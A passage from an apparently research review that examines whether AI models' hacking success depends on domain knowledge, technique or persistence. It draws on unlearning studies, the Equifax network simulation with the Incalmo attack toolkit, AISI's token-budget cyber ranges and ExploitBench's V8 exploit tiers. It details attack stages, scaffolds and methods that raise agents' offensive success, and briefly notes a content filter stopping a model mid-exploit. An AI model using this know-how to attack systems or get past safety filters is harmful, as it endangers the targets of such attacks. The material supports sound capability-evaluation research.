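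The same overlap appears in WMDP-Cyber, the standard security test and the counterpart of WMDP-Bio. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 questions sampled from it did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks for the command that changes a file's permissions, and another asks for a command that compresses files.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed a security dataset from pretraining, along with virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They compared ordinary filtering with a method that confines each subject to a removable module. On models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods made the model worse at predicting text from the removed subjects, with little loss elsewhere, and the effect grew with model size. But their security data consisted of research papers,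 and general-purpose code stayed in the training set. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can separate the academic literature on security from the rest, but not that the resulting model would be worse at hacking. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the method, cautions that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

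Jin, Ma and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether security knowledge is harder to remove than biology knowledge. They tried nine older methods on three models, making 27 attempts per subject. Removing security knowledge wrecked the model's general ability in 15 attempts, and removing biology knowledge did so in 10. One method, gradient difference, left scores on school-level maths problems at or near zero in all three models when it removed security knowledge, but did far less damage when it removed biology knowledge. This could mean that security knowledge is closer to step-by-step reasoning, although the training texts for the two subjects also differed. However, further training undid less of RMU's effect on security than on biology in all three models. Judging only by the test questions, security facts are not especially hard to remove.

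### No test of a filtered hacker

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have removed security knowledge from a model and then measured how well it hacks as an agent. Unlearning studies test models with questions instead. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), for example, reports that scores on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Cyber fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and checks for side effects with another multiple-choice test. Jin, Ma and colleagues also test maths and instruction-following, but not coding. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the training that would have let their models act as chatbots or agents.

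This is a serious gap, since a model can fail questions about security and still find flaws by reading code and trying things. Conversely, one missing fact could block a whole attack while barely changing the model's average score on questions.

With REX, such an experiment would take fairly few resources. After further training, the full version of Qwen3.5 scores 50.3% on the security questions and the reduced version scores 27.3%, but their general knowledge scores are 82.0% and 81.3%. The two versions are identical except for the deleted parts. Researchers could run both on the same capture-the-flag tasks, with and without reference documents, and add a coding test to check that the reduced version had kept its ordinary programming ability.

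### Rising knowledge across twelve models

Without that experiment, we can still check whether knowledge has risen along with other dangerous capabilities. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026 on 3,773 biology and chemistry questions. Knowledge rose in every family that had more than one model. The biology score rose from 66.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 88.2% for GPT-5.5. The rise was uneven in the Claude family. Its chemistry score fell from 75.7% to 71.2% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and its biology score fell from 84.7% to 78.4% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. These drops may not reflect lost knowledge, because the study counted empty replies as wrong, and Claude's service often returned nothing in another part of the study.

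The other two stages that Jin, Zhang and colleagues measured did not improve uniformly. Resistance to a user who raises the pressure over five rounds rose from 65.3 to 96.3 out of 100 in the GPT models, but only from 60.2 to 73.3 in DeepSeek's. All 12 models scored within 8.6 points of each other on how usable the harmful content is once a model complies, and the newest model in each of the three families scored somewhat higher, meaning more harmful, than the oldest.

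FUSE shows that domain knowledge has grown across successive general-purpose models, so knowledge remains a possible cause of rising scores elsewhere. But it provides limited evidence about persistence, because it leaves out long autonomous tasks by design and neither of its other stages measures execution. Only 304 of its questions concern specifically hazardous material, and the rest are mostly background science.

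Its small security trial tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on 75 public security questions, and all three scored above 98%. Yet even the best models of early 2024 struggled with beginner-level hacking tasks, so GPT-3.5-Turbo evidently lacked something other than the facts in those questions. Domain knowledge could matter more on harder questions, since the three open-weight models that Jin, Ma and colleagues used started at only 51% to 59% on WMDP-Cyber.

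### Biology tests that require action

Most earlier biology tests graded a model's answers to single questions, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out, so they mainly tested knowledge. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents software tools and three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments to pass DNA suppliers' safety checks, and writing a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. With scores corrected for refusals, every model tested beat the median human expert on all three.

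The models did best on tasks with published protocols. Two had perfect scores on the robot task, and one had a perfect score on fragment design. The models did worst at disguising fragments, which has no published method. The experts did about equally badly on the robot and disguise tasks, averaging 20% and 22%. Published knowledge seems to help the models a great deal, though the tasks also differ in how much original reasoning they need.

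In a follow-up in a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for the robot, and a human assistant ran them and sent back any error messages. The model usually fixed an error after seeing it once, and all three experiments produced the correct DNA, a higher success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that in simulation the model did not always check its work, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, the assistant made sure the programs were checked and corrected. The model had the same stored knowledge in both settings, which suggests that its failures in simulation were partly due to a lack of persistence.

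Three experiments is a small sample, and the laboratory version also used a different robot and gave the model the supplier's instructions. Liu and colleagues also did not vary the models' knowledge. No published biology test appears to give the same agent the same task and tools with and without the relevant domain knowledge.

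## Giving a weaker model the attack tools: the Equifax simulation

Researchers have tested the same model on the same hacking task with and without expert help, a kind of experiment that biology lacks. The help is software that carries out the technical steps of an attack, while the model chooses which steps to take. The best-known test simulates the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The real attackers got in through a flaw that had been public for two months, found login details stored in plain text, and took data from 48 databases. The simulation reproduces the network on 50 machines.

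Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. With only a command line and standard security tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped before finding the target machines. With the toolkit, it took all 48 database files. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the toolkit in 2 of 5 trials. It identified the flaw immediately and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up.

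The newer model's success was limited. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* counts an attack as successful if the model obtains at least one critical asset. On five of the nine simulated networks, no model obtained any without the toolkit. In the successful run that Anthropic describes, the model took at least two database files. However, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic post saying that Sonnet 4.5 can take all of the simulated personal data.

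Progress between the two models was also more gradual than the comparison suggests. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested Sonnet 4, which came between them, in the Equifax simulation. Given a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, Sonnet 4 took data from one database.

### What the toolkit supplies

Singer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built the toolkit, Incalmo, after studying how models failed at attacks on whole networks. In the best command-line setup, 47% to 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. Even when a task was relevant, the model got the commands wrong 6% to 41% of the time. The record of earlier work also became cluttered, and one run of 108 commands left 54,000 tokens of text for the model to keep track of.

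With Incalmo, the model writes short programs that call five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for useful information, and taking data out. Ordinary software with no language model turns each task into working commands, picking exploits from a library when needed. Incalmo also records what the attack has uncovered, suggests routes to a target, and keeps control of captured machines.

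Sonnet 4 obtained at least one critical asset on 37 of 40 simulated networks with the toolkit, compared with 3 of 40 with the command line. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Singer and colleagues also tested ten models with the toolkit on ten of the networks, and every model succeeded on at least six. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, took the data from every database in the Equifax simulation. But Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an unfamiliar network.

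### Did the older model lack strategy or technique?

Anthropic tentatively attributes Sonnet 4.5's lead to domain knowledge, such as recognising a type of flaw, and technical skill, such as building a working exploit. Because Sonnet 3.5 succeeded once the toolkit handled the low-level actions, Anthropic infers that the model already had the strategic reasoning. Anthropic adds that the model's giving up so early suggests a weakness in adapting when a first approach fails, which is a lack of persistence.

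But the toolkit also reduces the planning a model has to do, since choosing among five tasks is much easier than deciding what to type at an empty command line. When Singer and colleagues hid the suggested routes and the record of the network, the models succeeded on one to five fewer of the ten networks, so they could do some of the planning themselves, but not all of it. On the three networks where Sonnet 4 failed even with the full toolkit, it apparently did not understand that a scan from inside a network can find machines that a scan from outside misses. A model needs this kind of domain knowledge to plan an attack, and a library of exploits doesn't provide it.

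The evidence that Sonnet 3.5 lacked technique is indirect. Anthropic says the model could not build the necessary exploit, but in the run Anthropic describes, Sonnet 3.5 gave up before it got far enough to need one. Singer and colleagues had Sonnet 3.5 take over the toolkit's job of moving between machines, which includes using exploits, while the toolkit did everything else. The attack still succeeded on all three networks they tried, including the Equifax simulation. Sonnet 3.5 may have used a published exploit rather than writing its own, but it evidently had more technique than it showed in the run Anthropic describes.

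Both models were very likely trained on descriptions of the flaw, which had been public since 2017, so familiarity with it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. In one run, Sonnet 4 tried to write an exploit for a flaw in the same web software, but the code was wrong. A model needed better practical technique to turn such descriptions into a working exploit.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from general progress, because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 for security work. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that a small team at Anthropic worked on the model's ability to find and repair flaws in code and to test simulated infrastructure for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation, but testing simulated infrastructure is close to what the Equifax simulation measures. Anthropic describes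 the hacking skill of its earlier models, by contrast, as a by-product of making them generally useful. Comparing Sonnet 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 therefore mixes general progress with domain training. Comparing Sonnet 3.5 with and without the toolkit doesn't have this problem, since the model stays the same.

### A better-equipped computer

A less drastic form of help is to install more tools and let the model decide how to use them. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (April 2026) tested ten models from seven companies on 200 capture-the-flag tasks. Agents scored 9.5 percentage points higher on a version of Kali Linux (an operating system for security work) with over 100 tools installed than on Ubuntu, a general-purpose operating system. Giving agents tips for each category of task often made results worse.

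The tools give a model techniques it can run, whereas the tips are domain knowledge written as text. The results therefore suggest that the models lacked working techniques more than advice, although ready-made tools also save an agent the work of finding and installing them. Tools alone don't explain the Equifax result, because Sonnet 3.5 had Kali Linux when it gave up.

Structure designed for hacking may also matter less for agents that can organise their own work. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa et al., 2026) compared agents built for hacking with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code solved 19 of 30 tasks, about as many as the specialised agents. But dividing the work among specialised roles made results more consistent and reduced costs. All the agents struggled with the same categories of task, as one would expect if they lacked domain skill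 that no arrangement of roles could supply.

### Good answers and unfinished tasks

Some models know a lot about security and still solve few hacking tasks. Amazon compared its Nova Premier model with the earlier Nova Pro on security questions and 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Nova Premier did clearly better on the questions but not consistently better on the tasks (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*).

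They describe six attempts in detail. Nova Premier succeeded in one, a simple task that required unpacking a compressed program. In the other five, it identified a sensible approach but did not finish. On one cryptography task, for example, it worked out how to reconstruct a damaged key but never did the arithmetic.

Krishna and colleagues think safety measures were a likely cause of this apparent lack of persistence. Content filters stopped one attempt just before the model produced an exploit, and they suspect that safety training made it hold back in others. Amazon also scored only one response per task, so the model couldn't benefit from retries. Nova Premier may therefore be more capable than its score indicates, and we can't tell from the test whether it lacked persistence, lacked technique, or held back.

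*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across models on a collection of security tests from the firm Alias Robotics. Models scored 70% to 89% on knowledge but only 20% to 50% on carrying out tasks. The table gives results for four models, including the firm's own alias0 and alias1. CyberMetric and SecEval are multiple-choice tests, and Base is a set of 23 introductory hacking tasks.

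| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | Base | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 67% | 31% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 45% | 10% |

Among these four models, question scores are a poor guide to hacking ability. All four score within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but the best solves three times as many Cybench tasks as the worst. The model with the highest SecEval score, alias0, solves fewer than half as many Cybench tasks as alias1. These comparisons are more informative than the difference between 87% on questions and 28% on tasks, which may only reflect harder tasks.

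But persistence may not explain the gap. A model that answers questions well but fails at tasks might instead lack practical technique or coding skill. Test conditions also affect scores. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of Cybench tasks with one attempt each, while Anthropic reports 76.5% with ten attempts and a different setup.

### Execution with the plan supplied

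The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues is the purest form of this design. It gives the model the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to look up numbers and add them. All but the two smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first step when they answered without reasoning first, but the accuracy of the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

Larger models lasted longer, although any extra knowledge they had couldn't help them on the test. Some of their advantage on long tasks may therefore come from being more reliable at each step. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. With a fully correct record, the largest models (over 200 billion parameters) stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns, so their accuracy had fallen because of the mistakes in the record, not its length.

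They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, none of the models managed more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent and each one spoiled the total, Sonnet 4 would make about one error in 1,900 additions and GPT-5 about one in 9,800.

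Yet Sonnet 4, which could carry out hundreds of these simple steps, succeeded on only 3 of 40 networks from the command line. An addition is far easier than a step in an attack, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but carrying out simple steps reliably was clearly not enough for the attacks. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. The test also leaves out much of persistence, since the model doesn't have to decide whether to continue and gets no credit for correcting a mistake.

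### What newer models have changed

The large gap between knowledge and execution in 2025 has narrowed. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the success rate on the firm's hard tasks was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Both the models and their scaffolds changed over that period.

The June 2026 RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on whether a person or an AI agent carries out the attack. In earlier tests, people tried hacking tasks with advice from 2025 AI models. The advice produced no statistically significant improvement, and participants almost never solved the harder tasks. The researchers then gave the same tasks to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which solved each one in under an hour with little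 guidance. The agents had newer models and also did the work themselves, so the study can't separate the effects of better knowledge and better execution.

Anthropic no longer used Incalmo when it tested Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated networks. It expects such specialised software to become less necessary as models improve. If so, a model that is safe only because it can't do the technical work may not stay safe for long, and a test that withholds tools may give little warning.

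### Structure and technique in one package

Incalmo's main weakness as an ablation is that it supplies structure and security technique together. Its record of the network and its five broad tasks reduce the demands on the model's memory and planning, while its exploits supply domain skill. When Sonnet 3.5 succeeds with the toolkit, we can't tell which kind of help was responsible. The hints on the gpt-oss ranges had the same problem, since a plan of attack also contains domain knowledge.

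The toolkit also reduces the number of steps the model has to take. Singer and colleagues count 246 small tasks in a complete attack on the Equifax simulation, but a model with the toolkit can handle all 48 databases in a few lines of code. With a 99% chance of success at each step and no retries, a model would complete 246 steps about 8% of the time and 10 steps about 90% of the time. Its success rate would rise greatly without it becoming more persistent or more skilled.

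Two more experiments by Singer and colleagues come closer to separating structure from technique. In one, they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 ready-made low-level actions, including working exploits. The models still had the record of the network and the suggested routes, but none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. In the other, they kept the five tasks but had Sonnet 3.5 carry out all of them itself, and it succeeded on none of three networks.

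Taken at face value, the results show that neither ready-made technique nor the broad tasks were enough on their own, which fits the view that the two multiply each other's effect. But both experiments also restricted the models in other ways. In the one with low-level actions, the models could not improvise their own commands. In the other, Sonnet 3.5 had at most 10 interactions per task, which left little room to recover from errors. It also seemed weaker at searching captured machines for information than at the other four tasks, and failure at one task can block a whole attack.

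Even the list of five tasks contains some domain knowledge. Singer and colleagues took the tasks from frameworks that security professionals use to describe attacks, so a model given the list is also told how an attack usually proceeds.

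## Giving agents more tokens: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

Raising an agent's token budget doesn't change what it learned in training, so new domain knowledge can't explain a higher score. This makes the experiment cleaner than the one with the Incalmo toolkit. The agent may still discover things during the run, such as a password or the cause of an error, but it does so with skills it already had.

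Testers can score an agent at several token budgets by running it once up to the highest limit, recording how many tokens it had used at each success, and reading off the score at any lower limit. METR (2026) points out that this works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. An agent that expects a small budget may choose a quicker approach. Long runs also produce more history than a model can read at once, so AISI uses compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older part. Scores at high budgets therefore depend partly on how well the model summarises its own work.

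### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must take sensitive data from a protected database. The 32 steps include stealing login details, moving from machine to machine and working out how an unfamiliar program functions. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither range has active defenders or penalizes an agent for setting off an alarm. Failed attempts only use up tokens, so persistence probably helps more here than it would against a company that was monitoring its network.

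AISI has published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert, both for a 32-step attack. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from March 2026, gives 14 hours. AISI's posts from April onwards give the current figure of 20 hours, and AISI doesn't explain the change in them.

Counting steps makes an unfinished attack look closer to completion than it is, because the remaining steps take longer. The best run in the March study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equated with about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need. The other ten would take an expert an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for those the agent completed.

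### More tokens or a newer model

The March study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This is evidently a relative gain, since AISI later reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at that budget. The larger budget added about six steps for Opus 4.6, compared with about eight from 18 months of new models at 10 million tokens. Raising the budget takes no technical skill, and a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85.

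The study found that progress was log-linear, with each doubling of the token budget adding about the same number of steps (about two for Opus 4.6). If the pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times as many tokens to complete all 32 steps on average, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars per run. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs within 100 million tokens. The newer model evidently had an ability that would be expensive to make up for with more tokens.

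The researchers thought this was partly domain skill. In a passage that METR quotes, they suggest that newer models progress faster early on because they use tokens more efficiently, and that whether a model gets stuck or keeps going reflects "deeper specialist capabilities". The inference about specialist capabilities fits the arithmetic of retries, but an agent can also get stuck because it has lost track of its work. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* took the more cautious view that these records alone can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

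That later study offers weak evidence that models with similar hacking skill can differ in persistence. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Lower persistence could explain why both models did worse on the long task than models with similar scores on the short ones. But GLM-5.2 could also have lacked a particular skill that the narrow tasks don't cover, and AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

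Results on Cooling Tower are harder to interpret. In the March study, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested also failed, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of the range, so its failure is weak evidence about its knowledge of industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

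### Capture-the-flag tasks and measured trends

AISI also raised the budget on its narrower hacking tasks to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular raised its budget to 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, while older ones gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average.

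Larger budgets also lengthen a model's time horizon, which AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) defines as the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For the best models of the time, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

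A low token budget also makes progress on long tasks look slower. For models released over the preceding year, the fitted trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had based its published doubling times on the lower budget to keep models comparable. Without that cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

### How tokens grow with the length of a task

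AISI compared the expert time for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The data covered 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. In both fields, the relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

If *b* is 1, a task that takes an expert twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If *b* is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI also gives a rough guide of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Taken literally, this guide is much steeper than the fitted law, under which going from a minute to an hour multiplies the tokens by at most 60. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The task takes an expert 20 hours, so 30 million tokens is 1.5 million per expert hour. At that rate, a 40-hour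 week would need 60 million.

A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first because they need more tokens. If a model fails The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, we learn almost nothing about whether it could have finished with more. The similarity between software and security also suggests that longer tasks place comparable demands on an agent in both fields, which fits the idea of a general ability to keep going. But the comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved, and the hours a person needs are an imperfect measure of difficulty.

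The law also provides a way to check how much the budget matters. If running out of tokens were the only reason for failure, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, should lengthen the time horizon by a factor of 20 for *b* = 1 and about 72 for *b* = 0.7. The two horizons that AISI reports grew only six- and sevenfold. The calculation is crude, since the law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success 80% of the time. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many failures had another cause, such as a missing skill or an early mistake from which the agent never recovered.

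### Where extra tokens stop helping

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the pattern holds outside security. It covers six models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with token budgets raised well above the level testers commonly use. The table gives the average gain from exceeding that level.

| Test | Usual budget (upper end) | Raised to | Gain in points |
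|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable. The usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro was already large and less than doubled, so a small gain there isn't surprising. On HealthBench, the budget rose more than 600-fold with almost no effect, and every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. By contrast, all ten models AISI ran on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

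AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. A hacking agent can run an exploit to see whether it works, but a model giving medical advice in a test has no patient to observe. An experiment by McFadyen and colleagues supports this. They let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half the runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. But on mathematics and command-line tasks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to the final success rate, perhaps because models could already test their answers by running code.

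McFadyen and colleagues mention that HealthBench scores may also have levelled off because the test depends on knowledge the models lack, or because the automatic grader or their scaffold limited the scores. If knowledge is the limit, persistence failed to make up for missing domain knowledge on HealthBench. Much of biology probably falls between these cases. An agent can test a program that designs DNA, but it has to wait for a laboratory to find out whether an organism grows.

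### Why newer models gain more

AISI says that older models quickly stopped improving with more tokens because they struggled to track the state of a task, recover from failures and plan far ahead. These are three of the four parts of persistence. If AISI is right, persistence determines how much of its token budget a model can use. Budget and persistence therefore interact, as knowledge and persistence did in the invented table of success rates.

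The size of the interaction depends, though, on whether gains are measured in hours or as multiples. With 20 times the tokens, the best models' time horizon rose by 12 hours and the other model's by a little over three, but the increases were similar in proportion, at sevenfold and sixfold. The steeper trend at 50 million tokens is better evidence of an interaction. Doubling rates compare multiples, so a steeper trend means that newer models generally gained proportionally more from the larger budget than older ones did.

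Other results suggest that newer models keep going for longer without getting more out of each token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the rate of gain per token shows no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues similarly attribute the progress between generations mainly to reach (which tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts) and reliability (how often it solves them). Efficiency improved less consistently.

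Security is a partial exception. Newer models solved more of the capture-the-flag tasks, especially hard ones, and solved them more reliably, but they also needed significantly fewer output tokens on the tasks within their reach. This efficiency gain was one of the two largest among the six tests. It may well reflect domain skill, since a model that knows a type of flaw can look for it directly, although better planning and fewer mistakes would also reduce token use.

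Better hacking skill could even explain why newer models benefit more from large token budgets. If a model lacks the technique for step 11, going from 20 million tokens to 50 million won't help it. If it had that technique, it could put the extra tokens to use without being any more persistent. Larger budgets do help more capable models more, but the capability responsible may be either hacking skill or persistence, and both change whenever AISI tests a newer model.

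### What else tokens buy

Even with a single model, tokens are an imprecise measure of how long an agent persists. An agent normally rereads its history at every turn, which counts towards the budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, compaction began once the history passed 130,000 tokens. At that length, 10 million tokens cover about 77 turns. *Beyond Task Success*, a November 2026 test of how efficiently agents use tools, found that token use grew faster than the number of turns in all 27 models tested. Ten times the budget may therefore not allow ten times as many actions.

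Using more tokens also doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that every model used more turns on average in its failed runs than in its successful ones, typically about twice as many. On coding tasks, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that higher token use did not go with higher success. Neither result contradicts AISI's, because agents both use more tokens and fail more often on hard tasks. AISI varied the token limit, whereas these studies looked at how many tokens agents actually used. But the results rule out using an agent's token count as a score for persistence.

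An agent uses some of its tokens to reason before it acts. A model that reasons for longer may choose a better exploit on the first try, which raises its success rate per step but has little to do with continuing after a failure. AISI's curves don't separate these tokens from those the agent uses to carry out steps and correct mistakes.

Extra tokens can also go toward fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total token budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. At the largest budgets, the ten short runs did better on average, raising success from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The advantage shrank in newer models, and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath. This is some of the more direct evidence that persistence has improved,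 since a single long run helps only if the model can build on its earlier work. The researchers did not make the same comparison on the hacking tasks.

In July 2026, AISI promised a paper analysing its token curves. This appears to be *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, which Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They explain the smooth overall curve as the sum of many steeper ones. On a single task, an agent has little chance of success until it has used roughly the number of tokens the task requires, and then its chance rises quickly. Because tasks require different numbers of tokens, each increase in the budget brings a few more tasks within reach.

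They also found that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed on a given task varies little on a logarithmic scale. If the agent were making independent tries with a constant chance of success, the luckiest tenth of runs would use no more than about a tenth of the average number of tokens, and the unluckiest tenth would use more than 2.3 times the average. The narrower spread suggests that agents in long runs are mostly working through a task and not just waiting for a lucky try.

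This decomposition distinguishes between tasks, and between long and repeated runs, but not between persistence and domain skill. Jorgensen and colleagues also report that it is hard to predict from older models' results which new tasks newer models will solve. A direct test would raise the token budget for two versions of one model that differ only in security knowledge, and compare how far each version's performance rises before it levels off.

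## Making agents continue after they give up: ExploitBench

A larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops before using it. In November 2026, Kang and colleagues measured how much tests underestimate models' hacking ability for this reason. They gave two open-weight models the same tasks and the same limit of 2,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model, usually with a tool call. In one version of the test, a response without a tool call ended the attempt. In the other, the test software prompted the model to continue.

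### What ExploitBench measures

The tasks come from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which collects 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The agent receives the patch that fixed the flaw, so the test measures how well it can exploit a flaw, not whether it can find one.

An unfinished exploit still earns credit. The benchmark scores 16 capabilities in five tiers:

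- reaching the faulty code
- triggering the flaw, for example by causing a crash
- controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw
- reading or changing memory outside the sandbox
- taking control of the program, up to running any code the attacker chooses

Automatic checks verify each capability using values that change from run to run, so an agent can't pass by claiming success or reusing a published address. The agent can submit work any number of times and keeps credit for anything it has achieved once. The scores therefore show how far an agent had got when it gave up, which a pass-or-fail test would not show.

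Lee and Brumley originally allowed 300 turns. Most public models could trigger some of the flaws, but only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, and it did so on only two flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran arbitrary code on 18. The weaker models' runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns unused, and Lee and Brumley concluded that these models' reasoning limited them more than the turn budget did. But we would also expect a model that gives up too early to leave turns unused.

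ExploitBench also tested reminders during the run, with mixed results. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 instead of 16, though service failures also cut short about three times as many of its runs. Claude Opus 4.7 reached it on 12 either way, while its average cost per run rose by 55%. Some reminders were requests to submit partial work or wrap up, so these results don't isolate the effect of continuing.

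### More capabilities from the same models

Kang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. When the models could end their own attempts, DeepSeek did so in 96.7% of runs and MiMo in 92.7%. The rest ended because of errors or limits on text length. No run used all 2,000 turns, so raising the turn limit would have changed nothing.

Making the models continue raised the average number of capabilities from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo, though the MiMo averages rest on only one run per task. These figures compare separate runs, so some of the difference could be luck, but progress after the first attempt to stop also suggests that continuing helps. About half of the runs that continued past a first stop achieved something new (53 of 116 for DeepSeek and 22 of 41 for MiMo), gaining roughly 3.5 capabilities each.

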